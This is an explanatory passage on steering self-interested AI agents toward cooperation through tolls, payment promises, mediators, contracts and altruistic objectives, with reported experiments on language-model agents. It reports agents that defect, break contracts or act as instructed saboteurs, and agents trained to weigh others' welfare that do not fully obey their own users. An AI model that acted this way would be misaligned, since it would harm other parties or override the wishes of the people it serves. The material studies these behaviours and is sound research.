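To set this toll in advance, an operator generally has to know how delay rises with load and how many agents will come. It doesn't need to know the number of agents if it charges x·c′(x) at the current load and updates the toll as traffic changes. It also has to convert seconds into money. If a second is worth 1 cent to one principal and 10 cents to another, a toll of half a cent is equivalent to half a second of delay for the first and a twentieth of a second for the other.

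The toll saves 250 agent-seconds of delay, but the agents pay the equivalent in tolls. Each agent's delay and toll still add up to 1 second, so the whole gain goes to the operator unless it returns the money. An equal refund to all thousand agents would reduce each one's total to 0.75 seconds.

An operator that keeps the tolls may prefer a higher total delay. Suppose it runs both endpoints and lets the delay on the slow one rise to 1.5 seconds. It can then charge 0.75 on the fast endpoint and still attract 750 agents. Its revenue rises from 250 to 562.5, while total delay rises from 750 to 937.5.

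With a few large agents, each should pay a toll equal to the delay it adds for the others, (x − 1)·[c(x) − c(x − 1)], where x is the number of agents sharing a resource and c(x) is the delay each of them faces. An agent's delay and toll then add up to the change in total delay that its presence causes, and Rosenthal's potential equals the total delay. Any switch that lowers an agent's own delay plus toll therefore lowers the total delay, so the plan with the least total delay is always an equilibrium.

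Tolls may leave more than one equilibrium. In the three-agent game, the long plans take 15 seconds in total and the short plans take 6. When all three agents use their long plans, each agent's delay and tolls total 7 (5 seconds of delay and tolls of 2). If one agent switched alone to its short plan, its total would rise to 8. Without tolls it was indifferent between the two plans, so the tolls make the bad equilibrium more stable.

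### Directing some of the agents

An operator that can't charge tolls may still control some of the traffic. In Stackelberg routing, a planner places its share of the agents first, and the rest then choose selfishly. If the planner controls 300 of the thousand agents, it should send them all to the slow endpoint. The other 700 use the fast one and wait 0.7 seconds each, so total delay is 300 + 490 = 790 seconds, close to the optimum of 750. If it controlled 500 agents, it could reach the optimum.

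Suppose a planner controls a share β of the traffic to parallel endpoints and first fills those that are slowest under the best plan. Roughgarden proved that total delay is then at most 1/β times the optimum, however steeply delays rise. For linear delays, the limit is 4/(3 + β) times the optimum, or about 1.21 times when β is 0.3.

The principals of the directed agents may object that their agents wait 1 second so that others can wait 0.7. A company that cares only about its own 300 agents would send just 150 of them to the slow endpoint. Its other 150 would then wait 0.85 seconds each, and the company's total wait would fall from 300 seconds to 277.5. A large fleet owner therefore has some reason to spread its traffic even without a toll. In this case, the total wait for all agents would also fall, to 872.5 seconds.

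### Promises that cost nothing

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outside party that can't change a game's rules or fine anyone, but that the players trust to pay what it promises. In the paper's example, two agents choose between a fast provider, worth 6 to an agent using it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a provider halves its value to each agent. To get them to choose different providers, the outside party promises to pay agent 1 10 units if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 10 units if both choose the slow one.

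Agent 1 now does better on the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, getting 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 chooses the fast provider and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 chooses the slow one. Agent 2 always does better on the slow provider, getting 4 instead of 3 if agent 1 chooses the fast provider and 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 chooses the slow one. So agent 1 chooses the fast provider, agent 2 chooses the slow one, and the outsider pays nothing.

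Promises this large can be exploited. If both agents had the same principal, they could collide on the fast provider and collect 16 between them instead of 10. Promises of 2 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2 would be safer, because they lead to the same choices but a collision would earn the pair at most 9.

With U for payoffs, the lowest price of getting rational players to choose an outcome z is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)],

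which adds up the most that each player could gain by leaving z alone. It is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium. *Game Implementation* (2022) extends this result from single outcomes to sets of permitted strategies. A promise can confine players to such a set at no cost if no player would gain by leaving it while the others stay inside.

Promises of payment are therefore a very cheap way to move agents from a bad equilibrium to a better one. In the three-agent game, an agent's short plan is never slower than its long plan, and the two tie only when both other agents use their long plans. Promising one cent to any agent that uses its short plan in that case breaks the tie. All three agents then use their short plans, so nobody collects the cent.

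The best outcomes of social dilemmas cost more to secure because they aren't equilibria. In the server game, each agent gains 1 by defecting from mutual cooperation, so the price is 2, which equals what cooperation adds to the principals' total. In the two-endpoint example, each of the 500 agents on the slow endpoint could save 0.499 seconds by switching, so the price of keeping them there is 249.5, almost all of the 250 seconds saved.

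Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider can observe what the players do and that the players believe its promises. These promises can fail when players have private information. In one of their examples, the promise must favour one action by at least 7 in one situation and the other action by at least 1 in another. The outsider can't see which situation the player is in, so no promise works.

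The outsider may also have goals of its own. In the two-database example, ten agents split the price of either a $101 database or an equivalent $1,000 one. The expensive vendor could promise that any buyer will pay only $10 unless all ten agents buy from it. An agent's share of the cheap database is never below $10.10, so buying the expensive one is its best choice whatever the others do. All ten therefore buy it at $100 each, and the vendor never has to honour the discount.

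### Steering agents that learn

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to agents that learn over many rounds. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1. In each round, a mediator pays an agent a small bonus b for playing its part of the target equilibrium, plus 1 if any other agent doesn't play its own part. Playing its part then earns the agent at least b more than any alternative, whatever the others do.

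An agent that strays in a share d of rounds therefore has an average regret of at least b·d, so an agent with average regret r strays in at most r/b of the rounds. A smaller bonus costs less but lets agents stray in more rounds, and setting b near √r balances the two. The average payment and the share of rounds off target then both shrink as regret shrinks.

A fixed total budget isn't enough, because learners could outlast it and then stay at a worse equilibrium with little regret. The bound on the average payment also shrinks slowly. For two agents whose total regret is at most the square root of the number of rounds, it is 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.06 after a hundred million. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to tighten the constants in this bound. The guarantee doesn't cover agents whose average regret never shrinks, like GPT-4 in some of the simple cases described earlier.

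Steering is harder in multi-step games if the mediator sees only the moves agents actually make. Sometimes it can reward a good choice only at a point that play rarely reaches, so the payment there must be large. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on payments per round works for all such games, but steering is possible if the cap can grow over time.

### A mediator and a contract in the server game

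Players can also solve a dilemma without outside money, for example by using a mediator. A mediator is a third party that players may allow to choose for them, and its choices depend on which players have delegated. In the server game, suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Each pair of payoffs lists agent A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
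| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating is never worse for A than cooperating or defecting, and it is better than both if B delegates. This is true only because the mediator defects for a player who delegates alone. If it always cooperated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and A would still do better by defecting.

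Both agents defecting is still an equilibrium, because when one agent defects, the other gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. The mediator raises the price of stability from 1/2 to 1 but leaves the price of anarchy at 1/2.

A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose the agents agree that whoever defects pays the other 2.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
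| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating earns each agent 2 and defecting earns it 1, whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium and no money changes hands. An outsider would have to pay 2 to get the same result. But both agents have to sign first, and if each expects the other to refuse, neither gains by signing.

### What language models did with these tools

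Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared mediators and contracts with repetition and reputation. They used four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the server game.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or contribute it to a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and split equally. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
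- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower one gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with a second, who simultaneously decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they don't. A second player that keeps the returns from a full investment gets 20 and leaves the first with nothing.

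The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each to maximise its own points and paired the models in every combination.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. In the server game, a threat to defect forever after any defection sustains cooperation if this probability is at least 1/2. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent history. A richer version also showed the histories of that partner's earlier partners. The models proposed and voted on designs for mediators and contracts before playing.

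In the next table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
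| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, richer history | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, with or without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the richer form of reputation, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, so theory alone wouldn't predict such different results between them. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediators may be easier for models to understand. A contract states the new incentives outright, whereas a reputation is a history that each agent must interpret. The models also had no shared rule for judging a partner that had defected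 against a defector. Under the reputation mechanism, they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

Many failures under mediators came from the weaker models. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Such mistakes matter more with three players, because one refusal can stop the mediator from cooperating for the other two. The weaker models became less common during the selection simulation, which helps explain why mediators and contracts did equally well by the end.

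Payoffs can also be unequal even when the average is high. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would get if everybody defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Both figures varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde stresses that the ranking applies to these designs and that other designs could do better.

The experiment's software carried out every contract and every mediator's decision, and gave each agent a fixed identity. Deployed agents may have neither guaranteed enforcement nor fixed identities. If an agent can return under a new name after each defection, and others cooperate with newcomers, it can earn 3 per round in the server game instead of 2. The others would then have to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones.

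*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested mechanisms in a setting closer to a market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods, needed the other two, and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. After every 50 rounds, the researchers added programs that always cheated, up to a total of 16.

Over 200 rounds, the honest agents' average total gain was 1,556 with a mediator, 1,209 with communication alone and 1,130 with contracts. The mediator guaranteed delivery when both sides delegated a trade. Contracts required several steps, and agents using them completed less than a quarter as many trades as they did with communication alone. In 21.3% of the contracts that came due, one side broke the agreement despite a penalty worth twice the value of a traded unit.

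Contracts trailed even in the first 50 rounds, before any cheaters arrived. But each result comes from a single run. In a later test, replacing the simple cheaters with agents instructed to sabotage the market raised honest agents' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen think the saboteurs added useful trade, but chance could also explain the increase. The 7% gap between contracts and communication alone is therefore weak evidence, while the mediator's 29% lead is less likely to be due to chance.

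### Trade when values are private

Every player in *CoopEval* knew all the payoffs. When agents know only their own values, even a perfectly enforced contract may not secure all the gains from trade.

Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 cents. The seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 70, so they should trade. If each trader's own report affected the price it paid or received, the buyer would understate its value and the seller would overstate its cost. To make honesty optimal whatever the other side reports, a mediator has to charge the buyer 40, the lowest value at which it would still have traded, and pay the seller 70, the highest cost at which it would still have traded. The mediator therefore loses 30 cents, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

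In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if the possible costs and values overlap, no mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade without outside money while leaving both sides free to refuse. In this example, the best rule that needs no subsidy lets the two agents trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25 cents, and it captures about 84% of the possible gains. A more capable mediator couldn't do better, because the loss comes from the agents' incentive to misreport. The loss usually shrinks when there are many buyers and sellers, since each then has less influence on the price.

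Contracts have a further limit in that they can reward only behaviour that someone can specify in advance and verify afterwards.

### Mediating the choice of agents

These tools act on agents that principals have already deployed. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, a 2025 position paper revised in 2026, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediators should also influence which agents principals deploy. They treat this choice as a game in its own right. Each principal's strategies are the agents it could deploy, including their models, prompts and tools, and its payoff is the value it expects from the chosen agents' interaction, minus their cost.

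In their main example, two principals deploy agents to negotiate a contract. Each principal chooses a strong or a cheap model. Principal 2 can also add a market-price tool, which makes the deal slightly more valuable but shifts bargaining power towards its agent. Principal 1's payoff is listed first.

| | 1: strong | 1: cheap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **2: strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
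| **2: strong, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **2: cheap, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

At the only equilibrium, both principals choose cheap models and principal 2 adds the tool, for a total of 7.80. Both would do better with strong models and no tool. The highest total, 8.47, comes from cheap models without the tool, so the price of anarchy is about 0.92. If the platform bans the tool, the principals reach this total.

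The ban lowers principal 2's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85. Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula gives 0.05 as the payment needed to reach the same outcome without a ban. That payment would compensate principal 2 exactly and is far less than the 0.67 that the principals gain in total.

A mediator can also help by making recommendations. In another example, two principals each choose between two communication formats. If both choose the first, their payoffs are 5 and 3, and if both choose the second, their payoffs are 3 and 5. If they choose different formats, each loses 2. A mediator can flip a coin and recommend the same format to both. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each gets 4 on average when both follow it.

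For their case study, Madmon and Tennenholtz used data from bargaining games between 13 language models. They used each pair's average payoffs to define a game in which two principals, Alice and Bob, each choose a model. The only equilibrium they report is Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Alice and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for Bob, with a combined payoff of about 0.073.

Restricting both principals to Gemini models raised the combined payoff by 11.3%, but only if the platform also excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, a second equilibrium appeared that was worse than the original. In another scheme, the platform recommended a pair of models at random from a chosen distribution and offered vouchers for following the recommendation. This raised the combined payoff by 29.6%, or about 20% after the cost of the vouchers.

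Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated these gains from the payoff table, and no principals made the choices. The models are old, and a platform would need fresh data whenever a new model came out. Small errors in the average payoffs could also change which pairs are equilibria.

They acknowledge that intervention could stifle innovation and leave some principals or model developers worse off, and that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that could enforce payments. A platform that can enforce payments may have a stake in the result. For example, a company that sells Gemini models would profit from restricting both principals to those models, whether or not this raised the principals' combined payoff.

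## Giving agents objectives that include others' welfare

Tolls, contracts and mediators change the payoff of each choice but leave agents' goals unchanged. Market designers have to work this way because they can't decide what human buyers and sellers want, but a developer can decide, at least roughly, what an AI agent wants.

Computer scientists were choosing agents' objectives long before language models. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer asked how to assign private objectives to many learning programs so that together they score well on a "world utility", the designer's measure of success for the whole system. Paccagnan and Marden's *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) applied the same approach to assigning vehicles to targets and storing data in wireless networks.

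### Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

The simplest objective is total welfare, but agents may struggle to learn from it. Suppose a hundred agents each add an amount to welfare that varies randomly by about 1 from round to round. The total then varies by about 10. If an agent has a new action that adds 1 more than its old one, it would need roughly 800 trials of each to detect the difference reliably.

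Wolpert and Tumer therefore want an objective to be "learnable" as well as "factored", which means that whatever raises the agent's own reward also benefits the system. A marginal-contribution reward has both properties. It pays agent i the difference its presence makes:

Uᵢ = W(everyone's choices) − W(everyone's choices except i's).

Agent i can't affect the second term, so if only agent i changes its choice, its reward changes by exactly as much as welfare does. Most of the noise from agents that agent i doesn't affect cancels out.

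As in a team with a shared objective, the best outcome is then always an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. But the price of anarchy can be as low as 1/2. Suppose agent A can consult source x or source y, and agent B can consult source x or an empty source. Sources x and y are each worth 1, and consulting the same source twice adds nothing more. The table shows A's reward, then B's, then welfare.

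| | B picks x | B picks the empty source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A picks x** | 0, 0 (welfare 1) | 1, 0 (welfare 1) |
| **A picks y** | 1, 1 (welfare 2) | 1, 0 (welfare 1) |

If A picks x and B picks the empty source, the agents are in equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone. A would still earn 1 with y, and B would still earn 0 with x because A already covers it. Welfare is 1, while the optimum is 2. The result doesn't depend on the ties. If y were worth 0.99 and B's other source 0.01, both agents would strictly prefer to keep their choices, and welfare would be 1.01 out of a possible 1.99.

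Adrian Vetta proved that every equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal welfare in covering games like this one, where extra choices never reduce welfare and bring diminishing returns.

1. At s, each agent earns at least what it would earn by switching alone to its part in s*.
2. Because of diminishing returns, these alternative rewards add up to at least what all the parts of s* would add on top of s. That is at least W(s*) − W(s).
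3. Diminishing returns also mean that the agents' actual rewards add up to at most W(s).

So W(s) is at least W(s*) − W(s), and therefore at least half of W(s*).

Other reward rules can guarantee a better worst case. If agents that pick the same source split its value equally, B moves to x for a reward of 0.5, A then prefers y, and they reach the optimum. Paccagnan and Marden's formula gives equal sharing a guarantee of 2/3 of the optimum for two agents, but the guarantee falls towards 1/2 as the number of agents grows. The best rule they find for covering problems guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum for any number of agents. When there are many agents, this rule gives each agent about 42% of a source's value if two share it and about 25% if three do.

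The better guarantee has a drawback, because the optimum may no longer be an equilibrium. Suppose two agents can each pick a source worth 1 or another worth 0.4. The total is highest, at 1.4, when they pick different sources. But if each agent receives 0.42 or 0.5 when they share the better source, the agent on the poorer one will switch, and the total falls to 1. Under marginal-contribution rewards it would stay. A designer might therefore prefer marginal-contribution rewards if they can steer agents to a good equilibrium, and the rule with the better guarantee otherwise.

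Marginal contributions are easy to calculate for a list of sources, but hard for a team that writes software. The calculation requires an estimate of what the team would have produced without one member, and the others might have divided the work differently. Paying these rewards in money can also be expensive. If two agents are both essential to a job worth $10, each has a marginal contribution of $10, so the platform would owe $20. This isn't a problem if the reward is only a training signal.

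### Partial altruism

An agent that works for one principal will usually have to put that principal first, but it could still give others some weight. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, model this with a welfare weight α. If agent i's own cost is Cᵢ and the total cost is C, the agent minimises

(1 − α)·Cᵢ + α·C.

An agent with altruism level α is selfish at α = 0 and fully altruistic at α = 1. The price of anarchy still compares actual costs, not the costs as altruistic agents weigh them.

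This kind of altruism helps when there are many small users. In the two-endpoint example, an agent on the fast endpoint counts its own delay plus α times the delay it causes others. At equilibrium, 1000/(1 + α) agents use that endpoint. With α = 0.5, 667 agents use it and total delay falls from 1,000 agent-seconds to about 778, close to the optimum of 750. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) cites a proof that the price of anarchy falls as altruism rises when users are this small.

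With a few large agents, the worst case gets worse. The limit of 5/2 for linear delays becomes

(5 + 4α) / (2 + α),

which is 2.8 at α = 0.5 and 3 at α = 1. Chen and colleagues show that three agents are enough to reach it. For α = 1, their example is the three-agent game from earlier with V services that are twice as slow, so that a V service takes 2x seconds when x agents use it. If all three agents use their short plans, each waits 3 seconds, for a total of 9. If all three use their long plans, each waits 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 seconds, for a total of 27.

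Selfish agents would avoid this outcome and always reach the optimum, because in this version an agent's short plan is faster whatever the others do. If agent A alone switches from the long plan to the short one, its wait falls from 9 seconds to 8, but the other two agents' combined wait rises from 18 to 19. A fully altruistic agent therefore sees no benefit in switching, so the long plans are an equilibrium for altruists, with three times the optimal delay.

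Leaving a bad arrangement can hurt others until they leave it too, and an altruistic agent gives that harm more weight than a selfish one does. This happens in the two-database example, where ten agents split the price of the database they choose. Selfish agents can get stuck with the expensive database only if it costs $1,010 or less. That limit rises to $2,020 at α = 0.5, and there is no limit at α = 1, because when one agent leaves, the group still pays for the expensive database and also pays $101 for the cheap one.

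Altruism improves the best equilibrium. For linear delays, Chen and colleagues prove that the total delay at this equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum, so when agents are fully altruistic (α = 1), the optimum is an equilibrium. Altruistic agents therefore benefit more than selfish ones from a good default or a mediator's recommendation. In Vetta's games, altruism does not change the worst case, which stays at half the optimal welfare for any mix of altruism weights.

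Mixing altruistic and selfish agents can also cause harm, even when every agent is small. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) gives an example with three routes, which could also be endpoints. The first always takes 2 seconds, the second takes x/500 seconds when x agents use it, and the third always takes 1 second. Of 1,000 agents, 500 cannot use the third route. If everyone is selfish, those 500 take the second route, the others take the third, and each agent waits 1 second.

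If the 500 agents with restricted access are fully altruistic, each one using the second endpoint counts its own 1-second wait plus the 1 second it adds to the others' combined wait. That total is 2 seconds, so it has no reason to prefer the second endpoint to the 2-second one. If all 500 move to the 2-second endpoint, the selfish agents fill the second endpoint and still wait 1 second each. The altruists now wait 2 seconds each instead of 1, so total delay is 1.5 times what it was when every agent was selfish.

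This is the largest possible increase for linear delays in the class of networks that Brown studies, and it occurs when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. With delays of degree 3, the increase can reach 2.5 times. The example depends on unequal access. Brown cites a proof that altruists never raise total delay if the routes run in parallel and everyone can use all of them. But companies often restrict which services their agents may call, so unequal access could be common.

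### How much weight is enough

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, calculate the weight that agents need to stop overloading a shared resource, such as a limit on calls to a tool. Each of n agents chooses how much to use. If total use X exceeds the capacity C, the excess does damage that all the agents share, so agent i's payoff is

xᵢ − (β/n)·max(0, X − C),

where xᵢ is its own use and β is the damage per unit of excess.

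Suppose there are five agents and β is 1.6. Once the resource is overloaded, one more unit gives an agent 1 and costs it 0.32, a net gain of 0.68. The group as a whole loses 0.6, which is 0.12 per agent. An agent that gives weight α to the group's average payoff stops adding to the overload when α·0.12 is at least (1 − α)·0.68, so α must be at least 0.85. The general threshold is

α ≥ (n − β) / (n − 1).

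Below the threshold, every agent still takes as much as it can, so a weight of 0.8 has no effect in this model. With a hundred agents, the threshold rises to 0.994.

These weights look extreme partly because Mumcu and Yilmaz weigh an agent's own payoff against the group's average. Chen and colleagues use the group's total, and on that scale the thresholds are about 0.53 for five agents and 0.62 for a hundred. A value of α is therefore hard to interpret unless the designer states what it multiplies.

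Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the prediction with five small language models, a capacity of 20 and episodes of 20 rounds. With β at 1.6, overload was common at low weights and fell most sharply near 0.85, although some models improved more gradually. With β at 3, the predicted threshold is 0.5. The one model they tested at that setting kept overloading the resource at weights below the threshold and stopped at or above it.

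The language models only helped to propose amounts. A formula that already contained the congestion rule scored each proposal and picked the best. The formula's private score was the amount requested, without the agent's share of the damage, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The experiment shows that such a formula can control agents when the damage is easy to calculate, but it provides little evidence about whether a language model can judge how its actions affect others.

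### Contracts that leave something out

A designer who could write a perfect contract would have little need to change the agents, but Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that contracts for AI agents will usually be incomplete, an idea they take from economics. In their model, a contract's language sorts all possible situations into groups. The contract must apply the same rule throughout a group because its enforcers can't tell those situations apart. They call a group incontractible if no single plan is best in every situation in it.

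Their main theorem also assumes that, whatever mechanism the designer picks, in some situations no best outcome is an equilibrium for selfish agents. Average welfare must then fall short of the maximum by at least the probability of the least likely situation times the smallest welfare gap between a best outcome and a worse one. If that probability is 5% and that gap is 2 units, the average loss is at least 0.1 units.

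The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumption, so the main question is when the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues give two conditions, which the server game can illustrate. In that game, an agent always gains 1 by flooding the server.

- If the evidence looks the same whether or not an agent floods, its payment under the contract must be the same too. It still gains 1 by flooding.
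- If a contract can detect flooding but can't impose a penalty above 0.5, an agent still gains 0.5.

The result doesn't apply where contracts can cover everything that matters and penalties can be as large as necessary. Where either condition fails, an agent that cares enough about the group will behave well without enforcement. In the server game, flooding raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the two principals' total payoff by 1, so any agent with α above 1/2 paces its requests.

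Huang and colleagues also prove that if a best outcome is an equilibrium among selfish agents, it remains one when all agents give the same extra weight to total welfare. But altruism can add bad equilibria, as it does in the three-agent game. They mention similar findings for congestion games but set them aside, because those games have no fixed cooperative action and so aren't social dilemmas by their definition. This is a large exception, since agents that choose between servers or endpoints are playing congestion games.

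They tested the argument on five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. Two agents played either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the better choice only if the other player cooperates too. Each agent also chose how much effort to make, which was unobservable and so could not be covered by a contract. They prompted "selfish" agents to maximise their own payoff and "prosocial" agents to maximise the group's. The table shows how often the agents reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

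| | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced contract | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced contract | 39% | 87% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15% | 28% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced contract | 17% | 94% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, enforced contract | 32% | 82% | 98% |

Selfish agents with an enforced contract usually cooperated but put in little effort. When Huang and colleagues removed the hidden choice of effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under an enforced contract shrank from at least 60 points to 16, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. This supports the idea that contracts fail when what matters can't be observed.

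Agents with no instruction about whose payoff to maximise (the middle column) came within 5 to 15 points of the prosocial ones once they had a contract, even an unenforced one. This weakens the practical conclusion, because most of the large gap comes from telling one group of agents to be selfish. The prosocial agents' near-perfect scores mainly show that models can find the highest total payoff when asked to.

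A second experiment had agents catch fish from a shared pond over several months. Moving from the least to the most prosocial setting raised the total catch by about 120 units and kept the fish population alive about four months longer. Unenforced contracts added about 30 units. Enforced contracts didn't increase the catch, even though a complete contract was possible in this test, because the agents set limits that were too strict and seldom revised them.

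Huang and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gives to total welfare without being told to. Converted to α, the estimates are about 0.8 for GPT-4o, 0.1 for GPT-5.4 (not clearly different from zero) and zero for the other three. In *CoopEval*, too, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time without a mechanism. But some newer models sometimes put others first, as Claude Fable 5 did in Malenfant's hazard test.

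### Who would deploy an altruistic agent?

In the server game, an altruistic agent that meets a selfish one gets nothing for its principal, while the selfish agent gets 3. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a group of prosocial ones to collapse. They also prove that in dilemmas like this one, every agent does better if all are prosocial than if all are selfish. This is a good reason to want everyone to have prosocial agents, but it doesn't give any individual user a reason to choose one.

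Suppose each principal in the server game can deploy a selfish agent, which always floods, or an altruistic one, which always paces. The principals then face the same payoffs as the agents did in the original game, so each should deploy a selfish agent whatever the other does. The option of deploying altruistic agents therefore moves the dilemma from the agents to their principals.

An agent can avoid this problem by pacing only if it can verify that the other agent will do the same, and flooding otherwise. It earns 2 with another agent like it and 1 against a selfish agent, so a principal gains nothing by replacing it with a selfish one. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before they cooperate. A prompt that asks for prosocial behavior is easy to inspect, but the agent's owner could change it after the inspection. Values that come from training are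 harder to remove, but also harder for an outsider to check.

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng et al., 2026) provides some evidence that the effects of such training can persist despite contrary instructions. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on examples of cooperative reasoning from one game, then placed 100 copies in a different simulation, where agents must trade to survive. All the agents had prompts that told them to exploit others. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades and 85% of them avoided starvation, compared with 21.6% and 13% for untrained agents.

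A model provider could therefore give all its users agents that weigh others' welfare, and the users would gain if they mostly dealt with one another. But if a user told such an agent to put their interests first, it would not fully comply, and by the measures of Sourbut and colleagues it would be less aligned with its principal. The user might then switch to a provider with more obedient agents, unless a platform or a law required every provider's agents to weigh others' welfare.

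Altruistic agents might also persuade others to cooperate. In another test by Hsing and colleagues, teams of five discussed and voted on each move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against another team. Adding one trained agent to four untrained ones raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the trained agent could state its vote but not argue for it, the rate was 38%. However, the agents it persuaded were teammates who shared its payoff, and a rival's agent would have more reason to resist.

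Whoever sets the weights must also decide whose welfare they cover. In the pricing example with two sellers, agents that gave equal weight to both sellers' profits would have no reason to undercut a price of 15, and buyers would lose most of their surplus. If the agents also gave buyers' welfare the same weight, they would charge 10 and earn no profit for their principals.
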